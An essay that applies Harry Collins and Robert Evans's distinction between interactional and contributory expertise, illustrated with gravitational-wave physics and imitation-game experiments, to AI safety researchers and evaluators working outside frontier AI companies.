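# Interactional and contributory expertise for AI researchers outside frontier companies

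## Being able to talk about a practice and being able to do it

In the sociology of science, contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's specialist talk to make sound technical judgements in conversation, and people gain it through long contact with those who do the work. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, and his colleague Robert Evans published the distinction in 2002 and have revised it several times since.

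The distinction matters in AI safety. The companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the "frontier" companies), employ the people who know best how those models are made. Much of the scrutiny comes from outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, analysts who study how governments and companies should manage AI, and academics who study how to make models behave as intended. These outsiders have to judge work they have usually never done. Company staff choose the training data and discard a great deal. They watch training runs on thousands of chips and, when one goes wrong, decide whether to go back to an earlier saved state or patch the fault and continue. They also choose which tests to run before release and which to leave out. Papers report the results of these decisions but seldom how staff reached them.

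Some of what insiders know is unwritten. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews about the risks from AI, reports that many of the field's ideas are in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". That remark is about opinions on risk, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep engineering knowledge private. This raises the question of whether outside researchers need to have done the work or only need to be able to discuss it with the people who do.

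### A sociologist among physicists

Collins came to the distinction through his own case. He has spent more than 40 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, the tiny stretchings of space sent out by events such as the collision of two black holes. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes ten intense years from the mid-1990s, when he travelled to most of the field's conferences and emailed its members continually. He had not studied physics beyond his school-leaving exams, but over lunch with some of the physicists he noticed that he was holding his own in a technical conversation. "They are never going to give me a job," he told the philosopher Robert Crease, but a listener would have struggled to tell that he was the outsider. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, records that Collins described the ability as more than talking the talk but less than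 walking the walk, something like "walking the talk".

In all that time he had built no apparatus, done no calculations for the field and helped to write none of its papers. However, in a footnote to *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) mention that he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, disagreed with the physicists and got into a heated argument. They call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

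An argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish helps show what this fluency amounts to. Barish was then the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO's interferometers send laser light down two long arms and compare the returning beams to detect tiny changes in arm length. Borrowing a disaffected LIGO scientist's argument, Collins claimed that Barish did not know enough about noise to build the 4-kilometre machines with confidence on the basis of a 40-metre prototype. Barish had a strong reply. He said the prototype could already register displacements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, with no unexplained noise beyond perhaps a factor of two. The big machine would be a hundred times longer, which on his reckoning took the figure to the 10⁻²¹ that LIGO needed, and he considered the rest engineering.

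At this point in the annotated transcript, Collins stops and invites his readers to work out what he should say next. Most people who have followed every step cannot. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, an arrangement that increases the amount of light in the instrument. It had not, and the big machine would need it. He then asked whether a new configuration could bring noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, but he considered that noise technical, a matter of tedious hard work that did not threaten the project.

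Barish kept his opinion, and Collins thinks he was entitled to, because Barish was the director and had to answer for the decision, while Collins's own opinion had no consequences. But Collins had come up with the question a well-informed colleague would have asked, and reading a clear explanation of the physics is not enough to do that. Collins and Evans warn that a lucid account leaves readers feeling that they understand when they do not.

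Collins calls someone in his position a special interactional expert, meaning a person who has learned a field's specialist language but none of its practical skills. He added "special" later, after coming to think that practitioners must also learn the language to learn their craft. On this view, contributory experts normally have interactional expertise too, and an outsider who has only interactional expertise is the unusual case.

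### Five steps, and the gap after the third

*Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) sorts knowledge of a specialist subject into five steps. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, meaning facts short enough to fit on a beer mat. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's summary of the book, repeats its example that knowing the rule for the bishop does not make anyone a chess player. An AI equivalent, which is not from the book, might be that a language model predicts the next word. The next step is popular understanding, where a person grasps what the ideas mean and can pass them on. It works well enough for settled science but badly for anything that specialists still dispute.

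The third step is primary source knowledge. Collins has in mind a university-educated person who knows how to use a library and perseveres with the professional journals but never meets the people who write in them. The two steps above it are interactional expertise and, at the top, contributory expertise.

The important gap is between the third step and the fourth. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* quotes a passage from the book saying that the first three kinds of knowledge "might be said hardly to enter the category of specialist expertise at all". By that standard, someone who spends their working day reading papers about AI might hardly count as a specialist. The reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, or cannot write down, and which they pass on through contact. The first three steps require only the tacit knowledge that any educated adult has, while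 the last two require the tacit knowledge of specialists.

Early attempts by many laboratories to copy the TEA laser, a type of gas laser, show what a reader misses. Collins and Thorne (2026) retell the story in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, the natural place for it, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied what they saw there and mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This shortened one lead and so lowered its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes of current), which turned out to be essential, though nobody had to understand this to get it right. The explanation entered the literature only later, and Collins and Thorne add that by then a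 research field will have produced new unwritten knowledge somewhere else. Waiting for the papers to catch up therefore does not close the gap at the front of a field. If AI development works the same way, an outside researcher who reads everything will know the methods as they were some time ago.

In the second case, the papers themselves are misleading. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists an article by a physics professor who attacked the field's standard detector design, in which light travels through a vacuum. One recipient praised it as professionally done, by a man who knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of them meant to follow it up. Collins compiled eight reasons why, seven from the physicists' answers and one from his own understanding of how their training directs their attention. The reasons included that they had never heard of the journal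 or the author, that the author and the journal cited one another too much, that something was off about the style, and that the paper belonged to a family of attacks on relativity that physicists regard as out of date.

Some of this may not need immersion, since a careful outsider could look up the author's record and count citations. Collins and Thorne concede that someone might build an index of self-citation, but they doubt that anyone would know where to set the threshold, and they remark that their own paper, with its many references to Collins, might fail. The evidence is also limited in that it comes from a small group reading a single paper, but there are similar cases. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper that linked his old, disputed detections to bursts of gamma rays. His fellow specialists ignored it, though a reader could not have known to do so from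 the paper alone.

Collins and his co-writers use the term domain-specific discrimination for an insider's sense of whose results to trust and which papers the field ignores. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) describes it as a social judgement about scientists that specialists turn into a technical judgement about their claims. The paper's examples of what informs this judgement include a past working partnership with the experimenter, a history of failures and inside information, but also the prestige of the experimenter's university and even nationality. The last two look more like prejudice than knowledge. Physicists do decide whom to believe in these ways, so an outsider who learned to decide as they do would pick up their biases as well as their good judgement.

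Even long immersion may not be enough here. Collins and Thorne say that Collins, after 45 years, lacks the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that physicists complete before specialising and bring to such judgements. In this respect, an academic trained in machine learning starts ahead of a lawyer or political scientist who takes up AI, though Collins and Thorne do not draw this inference.

Outsiders also need access to practitioners. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) lists conditions for acquiring interactional expertise besides ability and energy. The group must have a rich language for what the newcomer wants to learn and must let the newcomer join its social life, and the newcomer must have the means to stay for a long time and come away unharmed. Gravitational-wave physicists let a sociologist into their conferences for decades. Companies that compete with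 one another on training methods have much less reason to let outsiders in.

### Learning the talk without the practice

All this rests on what Collins and Evans call the separation principle. A community needs both talk and practice, because if nobody built detectors, there would be no language of detector-building to learn. But a single member can learn the language, and with it come to understand the practice, without building detectors. Collins and Evans hold that this understanding, which shows in question and answer, can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, though they do not claim that conversation teaches anyone to do the practical work.

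Collins's early illustration, from 1996, starts with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak we would not understand it. Lions' knees bend the wrong way for chairs, so a language made by lions would not have chairs in it as ours does. But a lion cub that could hold a conversation and was brought up among people would learn to recognise and discuss chairs without ever sitting on one, because the people around it sit. On this view, an individual can learn a language shaped by the bodies of the group that speaks it without having the same kind of body.

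The principle depends on Collins and Evans's view that talk is itself a practice, full of tacit knowledge about what to ask and what to leave unsaid. If language were only a set of statements, a person could get all of it from books and the separation would be of little interest. They use the term "practice language" for the way of speaking that belongs to a particular activity. They also suspect that a person who has only the language would lose or distort it without regular contact with those who do the work. They say this idea still needs testing, and at least one critic has disputed it.

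A bolder version, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that in principle no test using only language could distinguish the most fluent non-practitioners from practitioners. Collins has tested his own fluency this way in the imitation game, where judges question a hidden practitioner and a hidden non-practitioner and try to tell them apart.

Some physicists doubt that talk can convey so much understanding. Collins supports his position with observations of technical committees, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where members discussed other people's results and did no calculations or experiments. Collins and Evans went on to say that many physicists do not need mathematics. A reviewer for Physics World found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. Both observations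 can be true, because committee members may do no mathematics in a meeting but follow the discussion better for having done a lot of it elsewhere. Watching the committee cannot settle whether a member without that background would judge as well. The same doubt applies to an outside researcher who discusses training runs fluently but has never trained a model.

### One trade each

Collins's best argument for taking talk seriously comes from the division of labour inside science. He draws a field as stick figures, each with a hammer and anvil and a number marking its speciality, with waves of conversation passing among them all. A newcomer training as a physicist learns the practical work of one speciality and depends on conversation for everything else in the field, exactly as the sociologist does. Collins therefore considers the outsider "not much worse off than the novice".

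Collins describes expertise with a fractal model, in which the same structure recurs at every scale. People who design mirror suspensions, for example, form a group with its own skills and language. They belong to the larger group of interferometer builders, who belong to gravitational-wave physics, and so on up to physicists, scientists and speakers of English. At each level, people practise something narrow and understand their neighbours through a shared language. Collins and Evans conclude that nearly all expertise is mostly interactional.

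The model implies that most staff at a frontier AI company are interactional experts in most of the company's work. An engineer who filters training data knows that work from doing it, but she knows how the chip cluster behaves, or why a colleague distrusts a certain safety test, because people tell her. This inference assumes that teams talk to one another, which a company that walls off its projects would partly prevent. If it holds, an outside researcher mainly lacks the daily conversation and, to a lesser extent, the one narrow skill. A former employee would also be speaking from practice about only one part of the company and from conversation about the rest, so an interviewer ought to find out which part that was.

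Findings about AI researchers in general partly fit the model. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% of participants had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Only 8% had heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to guide an AI by what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in the survey, says that AI researchers are typically experts in one of many branches and that this does not make them experts in the others, including safety. Knowing vocabulary is a crude measure of expertise, and a researcher could test models competently without knowing these two terms, which come from the theoretical end of AI safety. Still, the figures suggest that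 AI development and AI safety are separate groups, each with its own language, and that both outsiders and employees may be fluent in one and beginners in the other.

Collins and colleagues use the term "technical referred expertise" for practical skill from one field applied in another, as when someone trained in high-energy physics works on gravitational waves. The term applies only if the person has at least interactional expertise in the new field. Otherwise the person supplies a "deliverable", such as the solution to a set of equations, and specialists in the receiving field take responsibility for fitting it into their work. The same distinction would apply to tests of AI models. A virologist who writes exam questions to a company's specification provides a deliverable. If she also says what the model's score means for the risk of misuse, she needs to know how people test models and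 how those tests go wrong.

### An unsettled border

Interactional and contributory expertise seem easy to tell apart when the practice involves welding or vacuum pumps, but they are harder to separate when the work itself consists of words. Peer reviewers have seldom practised the exact technique a paper describes, so Collins regards them as drawing mainly on interactional expertise, but their reviews change what the field publishes and believes. The same is true of members of technical committees. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and colleagues admit that they have no answer to this problem, and that it also arises in literary criticism, where the practice is itself a kind of talk. They suggest that the problem is philosophically irritating but has no practical consequence. The 2024 paper still calls the boundary "fuzzy", and says that technical managers contribute to a field although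 they cannot carry out its procedures.

The difficulty of separating talking about a practice from doing it matters for outside AI researchers because so much of what they produce is written judgement. A governance analyst whose memo changes a company's testing policy has contributed to something. One solution is to ask each time which practice is in question. An evaluator who designs and runs tests has contributory expertise in evaluation, but may have only interactional expertise in training models, or none. The analyst may be a contributory expert in drafting regulation. Collins and Evans reason similarly about members of the public who improve technical decisions, and say that more often than not these people bring contributory expertise of their own.

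The minimum required for interactional expertise is also disputed. In 2002 Collins and Evans defined it loosely, as enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with specialists and carry out a sociological analysis. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy wanted to return to that broad sense because it would let more people with relevant experience into technical debates. Collins and Evans refused, arguing that a loose definition would count as experts the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism, since those parents had a strong interest in the question and had often read a good deal. Under the strict definition, an expert needs long immersion in specialists' conversation, which few AI researchers outside frontier companies could show. A loose definition would include nearly anyone who can get through a meeting with an engineer without embarrassment, so meeting it would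 be little guide to whether that person's judgement is reliable.

No published work seems to apply Collins's distinction between interactional and contributory expertise to people who work on AI safety, though a limited search could have missed some. Collins and Thorne use the wider theory to examine what language models lack. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, ask which kinds of expert such evaluations need, and warn that without adequate expertise the results could mislead. The nearest match is a conference abstract of August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, which discusses what AI safety expertise is. It describes AI safety as a "trading zone" where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments collaborate, but does not mention Collins's distinction. Applying the distinction to evaluators, governance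 analysts and academics is therefore an inference, drawn mostly from gravitational-wave physics.

Domain-specific discrimination works in physics because the specialists largely agree on whom to ignore. But *Big Picture AI Safety* found AI safety more divided on important questions than an outsider might suppose, so a researcher who learns to talk about the field in one office may also pick up that office's list of people to ignore.

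## How far talk without practice can go

Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis holds that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become so fluent that nobody could tell them from a full practitioner "in any test involving language alone". This assumes the person has had every chance to absorb the language, which hardly anyone gets, so the hypothesis does not imply that a few months of meetings would make anyone sound like an insider. It also does not imply that a fluent outsider could do the job, because a test of language alone leaves out the practical work.

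Collins illustrates the hypothesis with a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth and who spends a great deal of time talking with tennis players. If it is right, this person could come to understand tennis as well as someone who had played it all their life.

Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a claim worth making because it gives researchers so much to attack. They did not really believe it, and ran tests with blind people to find out where it failed. They were surprised when it held. They have since weakened it a little. Children who grow up without language never learn to speak fluently, because part of the brain has not developed in infancy, so a person disabled from birth may lack something that no later conversation can supply. Collins now suggests limiting the claim for people who have been unable to do something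 from early in life. The exception hardly matters for outside AI researchers, since the experience they lack is not acquired in infancy.

The hypothesis is also hard to test. The experimenter has to show that a person who fails had every opportunity to learn the language, and that a person who passes learned it only from talk. Collins and Evans admit that both conditions are rare. A defender can therefore attribute almost any failure to too little contact, which makes the hypothesis hard to falsify in Popper's sense.

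### Passing as a physicist

The mathematician Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on the imitation game, in which a hidden man pretends to be a woman and a judge questions him alongside a real woman. Collins experimented with this version in the late 1980s, to little effect, and from 2004 he and Evans used the game to look for interactional expertise.

In the gravitational-wave version, a specialist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and another specialist through a go-between who hid the addresses. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) points out that Evans failed the test. He knew a lot about the subject but had not spent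 time among the physicists. This fits the view that contact teaches something that information does not, but the comparison is between only two people, both of whom developed the theory.

The organisers restricted the game in several ways that limit what the result means. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions, so the game did not test whether Collins could follow a derivation, which is one way physicists check each other's claims. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate and what the supervisor wore. Insiders might well unmask an impostor that way, and the shared history behind such questions also helps them decide whom to trust. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and told the judges to concentrate on substance, so the game did not test whether Collins could pass as a physicist in conversation. The judges also read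 finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions. The result shows that Collins could answer conceptual questions in writing in a way that specialists found as sound as a colleague's answers. That is impressive for someone without a physics degree, but it falls well short of understanding the field as a physicist does, and nine judges looking at one pair of respondents would probably miss a small difference between them.

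The physicist Alan Sokal, a well-known critic of sociologists who write about science, told Nature that he was struck by Collins's skill. In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Collins quotes him as adding that a sociologist who wants to explain how culture shapes scientific theories needs to know the field "virtually, if not fully, at the level of researchers". Collins disagrees because he found that he could do his own kind of sociology without that knowledge. Even if Collins is right, fluency that is enough for one purpose may be too little for another.

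Collins took a second test in 2015, partly to see how much expertise he had lost since he stopped going to most of the physicists' meetings (Collins 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions. One asked whether a single detector could establish the position and distance of a continuous source, and another asked which kinds of noise a future detector would avoid by being underground and very cold. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups of markers, including Collins himself, then scored the 72 answers in random order from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total for eight answers was 32.

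| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists familiar with the work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well ahead of physicists outside the field. Those physicists did little better than the social scientists, even though the best of them had learned about gravitational waves from seminars, popular articles and papers they read for peer review and policy committees. Nobody has tested whether this result carries over to AI. If it does, an academic with a strong machine-learning background who has only heard talks by company staff may know less about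 how those companies train models than either the academic or the staff assume.

The scores also depended on who marked the answers. The two social scientists with no connection to the work gave everybody between 17 and 20, so they could not tell the specialists from the rest. Two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern did only slightly better, averaging 22 for the specialists and 18 for each of the other groups, including Collins. Collins concludes that the public is easy to fool because all experts look alike to them. By the same reasoning, a minister or journalist who finds an outside AI researcher convincing has learned little about whether the people who train models would agree.

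Collins's own score of 25 was good overall but hid a mistake that he discovered only after many inquiries. He marked the specialists down to 23, partly because he was sure they had got the question about the underground detector wrong. He believed the main reason to build underground was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air about. Physicists had thought so ten years earlier, but had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground were the serious problem.

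### Blindness, colour and pitch

One man's performance is weak evidence about people in general, so Collins and Evans also played the game with groups. They reasoned that a minority hears far more of the majority's talk than the majority hears of the minority's, so blind people should pass as sighted more easily than sighted people pass as blind. In each game, a judge sent questions by text message to a member of the judge's own group and to a pretender from the other. The blind did far better at passing than the sighted, by 86% to 13%.

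The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, and the judges were told to ask only about adult experience. One sighted judge asked how accurately people can tell whether a tennis ball has touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind participant, who was pretending to be sighted, replied that players are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge could not spot a gap of one millimetre. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, present this as close to a pure case of understanding through language, since the participant would not have come across tennis before going blind. The answer is good, but some of it could come from thinking about how small a millimetre is.

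The colour-blindness game worked the same way. In an American Scientist interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, Collins says that judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colours, because colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People with perfect pitch are the minority, so the theory predicts that they will pass as people without it more easily than the reverse. Collins implies that this happened. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and their co-authors summarise the games by saying that people well socialised in a group's language talk indistinguishably from those who also have the practice.

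These results support outside researchers less than they seem to. Blind and colour-blind people have had a lifetime of immersion, which no evaluator or policy analyst will get. A reviewer for American Scientist (2008) also found the experiments "rather strange", since they treat an ordinary capacity such as seeing colours as a contributory expertise. Most people talk about colours, so someone learning to talk convincingly about red has much more conversation to learn from than someone learning to talk about training runs. Later games ran around 200 rounds in a country, on subjects such as religion and sexuality. In South Africa, white people understood black people much better than the reverse, whereas researchers had argued that the opposite held in the United States. Collins suspects that changing power relations play a part, in which case contact alone does not determine who understands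 whom.

A sharper criticism came from Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans and a co-author of the 2006 paper. Ten years after that paper, he and a colleague, Lima, argued that the game measures the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they know which question will catch a pretender. Judges who see colours have no equivalent question to ask. Collins and Evans accept that the judge, the pretender and the genuine respondent all affect the outcome. They reply that a colour-blind judge who knows what other people believe about colour-blindness has learned it through talk, and that a pretender still has to come up with plausible answers. The reply is reasonable, but the 86% and 13% then reflect both the pretenders' fluency and the judges' skill.

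Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, tried to separate these. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to think aloud, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. This produced 32 descriptions. Then 221 judges decided, one description at a time, whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and 39 sighted specialists who train blind people to get about safely. Every judge saw the same material, and nobody both pretended and judged. In the earlier blindness game, some people had played several roles, but the analysis had treated their results as independent.

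As expected, blind judges could spot sighted people pretending to be blind, scoring 0.94 on a measure where zero means guessing, while sighted judges scored 0.44. But blind participants failed to pass as sighted to sighted judges, who scored 0.67 when the theory predicted zero. Blind judges scored 0.24 at spotting blind people pretending to be sighted, which was no better than chance.

Defenders of the hypothesis have some grounds to dispute this result. Seven of the eight blind participants had been blind from birth, and Collins has since excluded such people from the claim. All the blind participants gave their genuine account first and all the sighted participants gave theirs second, which may have affected the results. The fakes were also fairly good, since judges across all groups were right in only 59% of 7,072 decisions. But Arsal and colleagues think judges who can ask their own questions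 are more likely to catch a pretender, so removing the questions should have made passing easier. I would not call the hypothesis refuted, but its best-controlled test went against Collins and Evans's most important prediction.

The trainers' results are more relevant to people who work alongside a group without belonging to it. The trainers had a median of 13 years in the job. They scored 0.68 at telling blind people from sighted pretenders, while the sighted judges, most of them students, who rarely met anyone blind, scored 0.44. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the advantage may be real but modest. Nobody asked the trainers to pretend to be blind, so the study doesn't show how well they could speak as a blind person.

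### What Collins won from Barish

The argument with Barry Barish about noise in the LIGO detectors tested Collins harder than the emailed questions in one respect, because Barish could answer back. Once Collins had established that the prototype had been running without power recycling, he asked why the big machine would need the extra light from recycling if, as Barish claimed, its length would provide the rest of the improvement.

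Barish explained that a longer instrument needs more light to fill it. Light arrives as separate photons, and too few of them make the measurement grainy, an effect physicists call shot noise. The answer was sensible, but it gave Collins an opening, because it meant that the big machine would run in a configuration that had not been fully explored on the prototype, and Barish's noise figures came from a different one. Barish conceded that the change could bring noise of its own, but only technical noise. Collins replied that Robbie Vogt, the previous director, had reported unexpected noise whenever the configuration changed, and Barish put that down to technical noise as well.

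Collins had found a real gap. The claim that greater length would provide the remaining improvement held only if nothing else changed, and something else was going to change. But the argument had then shifted to whether engineers could be relied on to remove a kind of noise nobody had yet seen. Barish had experience of building instruments, while Collins was relying on other people's opinions. It is also unclear from the transcript how much of the case was Collins's own, since he was arguing from the objections of Bob Spero, a LIGO scientist who knew the prototype well. LIGO's upgraded detectors registered a gravitational wave in 2015, so engineers did eventually get the noise down, but this does not settle whether Barish had good grounds for his confidence in 2000.

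Collins wrote that he was not really contradicting Barish, because "nothing turns on what I think". When a science is specialised and has no direct effect on the public, he leaves such decisions to the small group of scientists who work on the problem.

Collins allowed a possible exception that is closer to the situation of AI. If a large flux of gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer, somebody would have to decide whether to take a disputed detection seriously before the physicists had finished arguing. Collins suspected that interactional expertise would count for more in such a case. He and Evans later explained that scientists who have to reach a conclusion tend to pass over their remaining uncertainty, and that an outsider who understands the arguments can point it out. Without changing their minds about the detection, the physicists might then tell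 the government that the chance of a real effect was too small to justify more physics research but large enough to justify caution if lives were at stake. Collins and Evans insist that concern for the public is no substitute for understanding the science. By this reasoning, an outside researcher who points out the assumptions behind a company's safety claim does something useful even if the company remains free to disagree.

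Collins failed when he tried to produce a data analysis of his own, whereas with Barish he had been testing somebody else's reasoning. The failure is the clearest case of his fluency not being enough, though Collins and Evans describe the attempt too briefly to support a strong conclusion.

### Does understanding need practice?

Ribeiro and Lima's objections go beyond the judges. They distinguish people who have only talked with practitioners, people who have also been close enough to watch the work, and people who have done it, and they argue that the kind of immersion determines how deeply a person can understand. Their evidence includes trainees and translators who found that seeing the work itself helped them greatly. They also say there is no example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone, since Collins himself visited all the detectors.

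Collins and Evans answer that their critics have confused what is efficient with what is necessary. They agree that a site visit helps, but it also brings people into conversation with practitioners. If a study finds deeper understanding among people who got closer to the work, either what they saw or the conversations they had could be responsible. They add that a visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of unfamiliar displays, and learns nothing from them about how the instrument detects gravitational waves.

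Their best example concerns TAMA, a relatively small detector in Tokyo that had unexplained noise. Many people blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube did not affect the output. At a conference in Kyoto, Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, who convinced him otherwise by telling him about the shaking. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but he and Evans say that this makes no difference, since Sanders certainly had not. A senior physicist had learned a physical fact from a sociologist through talk alone. But Sanders was in charge of building a larger detector of the same type, and probably needed that background to see the story's implications at once.

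Both camps think that people who can get near the work should do so, and Collins and Evans say that anyone offered the chance to take part would be a fool to refuse. The camps disagree about outside researchers who can only interview company staff. Collins and Evans think these researchers will learn more slowly but can still become fully fluent, while Ribeiro and Lima think there is a limit that no number of interviews will overcome. No experiment has settled the question, though the 2021 study gives the critics some support.

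The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that computers would never be intelligent without bodies like ours, pressed the same kind of objection further. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, countered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could extend what she learned through it to things she had never done. Collins found it more interesting that she had become so fluent with so little physical experience.

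Ribeiro and Lima added that people had fed, carried and loved her, and that she had been a daughter and a friend. Collins and Evans concede that her case is therefore not good evidence that a minimal body is enough. They also admit that Sacks, who was writing for another purpose, is not a reliable source for their hypothesis. But they ask where she learned about other people's lives, if not from conversation.

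Outside AI researchers have the same kind of bodies as company staff, so this objection does not apply to them directly, but the idea of extending one's own experience does. Many outsiders have written code or trained a small model, and they may extrapolate from that to understand talk about large training runs. If Dreyfus and Selinger are right, small-scale practice is worth having even when it does not match the work in question. Extrapolating from it also carries the risk that Collins found in Barish's argument, that something unimportant at small scale may matter at large scale.

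### Who counts as fluent, and in what

Goddiksen, like Plaisance and Kennedy, thinks that Collins and Evans changed their definition of interactional expertise from being able to hold an interesting conversation with specialists to being able to pass the imitation game. Collins and Evans deny that passing was ever a requirement. Most of their games compare the pass rates of groups, so the results cannot certify individuals. They do ask anyone who claims interactional expertise to imagine a game restricted to technical substance, and to work out which questions they would fail and whether those failures would matter for their intended work. Still, Goddiksen has a point, because Collins and Evans now count three uses of the term and admit that their first published definition was not careful.

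Goddiksen would also count classroom teaching as a way to acquire interactional expertise. Collins and Evans reply that a classroom teaches people to talk about science as teachers present it, which is quite different from how researchers at the forefront of a field talk. The same presumably applies to a university course on language models.

Plaisance and Kennedy object to the imitation game because it rewards people for sounding like the experts. They point to the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and then challenged its assumptions. Researchers assumed they had to show a drug was safe before patients could have it. The activists argued that for people with a fatal disease and no other treatment, an experimental drug with bad side effects could be less harmful than going untreated, and the researchers changed how they ran trials. Plaisance and Kennedy think these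 activists would probably have failed an imitation game, because they were critical of the medical establishment and did not talk like its members. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and a university career, like the physicists he was imitating. Plaisance and Kennedy cite a suggestion by Selinger and Mix that a better sign of interactional expertise is a conversation that makes both sides see they must re-examine an assumption.

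Collins and Evans agree that the game may set an impossibly high standard, but they still require long immersion because they fear admitting people who merely feel strongly. The activists had done the immersion, so the two sides disagree less about this case than they seem to. The example is weaker than either side would like, though, because Steven Epstein, the sociologist whose study made it famous, thinks the activists' fluency mattered less to their success than Collins and Evans claim. For outside AI researchers, the useful part of the objection is the warning about imitation. Someone who has learned to talk exactly like company staff may also have stopped asking the questions that company staff do not ask.

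The American Scientist reviewer thinks Collins and Evans's scheme makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably the relevant one, but works less well when several compete, and Collins and Evans have not really solved this problem. The example is Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that thousands of plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The litigation led to a landmark Supreme Court ruling in 1993. Judges had to decide how far to admit epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooled re-analysis of earlier studies. A judge fluent in all four would follow the witnesses better but would still have to decide which field should prevail.

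Collins and Evans call the ability to judge between experts meta-expertise, and their standard advice is to ask astronomers about the stars, not astrologers. This helps little when all the candidates are respectable. For example, security specialists, machine-learning engineers and statisticians can each claim to be the right people to interpret a test of whether a model could help someone break into computer networks.

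### Three questions to ask of a task

Whether outside researchers can manage with talk alone depends on the task. Three questions, inferred from the cases above, help to distinguish tasks where talk is enough from those where it is not. Collins and Evans do not set them out in this form.

Talk without practice is more likely to be enough when the output can be given in words than when somebody must build or run something. Everything Collins succeeded at took the form of questions, answers and explanations. Critiquing a company's published safety argument is a task of this type. Measuring what a model can do requires somebody to run the model, although one capable person on a team may be enough. Mathematics is written down, but it belongs with building and running, since the organisers of the first physics game excluded it and Collins failed when he tried data analysis.

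How far an outsider can get by talk depends partly on whether the specialists themselves settle the matter by talk. Funding committees and peer reviewers mostly discuss reports of other people's work, so an outsider who has the language is doing much the same thing as the members. By contrast, only building the machine would show whether engineers could remove Barish's technical noise. An outsider can ask a practitioner what they would do next if they doubted a result. If they would call a colleague, fluency may be enough. If they would repeat the run, an outsider who cannot repeat it, or get someone else to, has to rely on the practitioner's word.

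Collins could press Barish as hard as he liked because Barish would be blamed if the detector did not work. An outsider who advises a company or a regulator is in a similar position to Collins, and can do the job by finding gaps and keeping uncertainties in view. But an outsider who signs a statement that a model is safe to release is in Barish's position, and needs either the practical experience to support that judgement or a colleague who has it and will also sign.

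## What evaluators need

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities choose what to test for, build the tests, get the best performance they can out of the model, score its attempts and decide what the scores mean. Some also review the documents in which companies argue that their models are safe. The previous section suggested asking whether a task's output can be put into words, whether specialists would settle a doubt by talking, and who is responsible for the decision. The table applies the first two questions to each task. How it sorts the tasks is an inference from Collins's theory.

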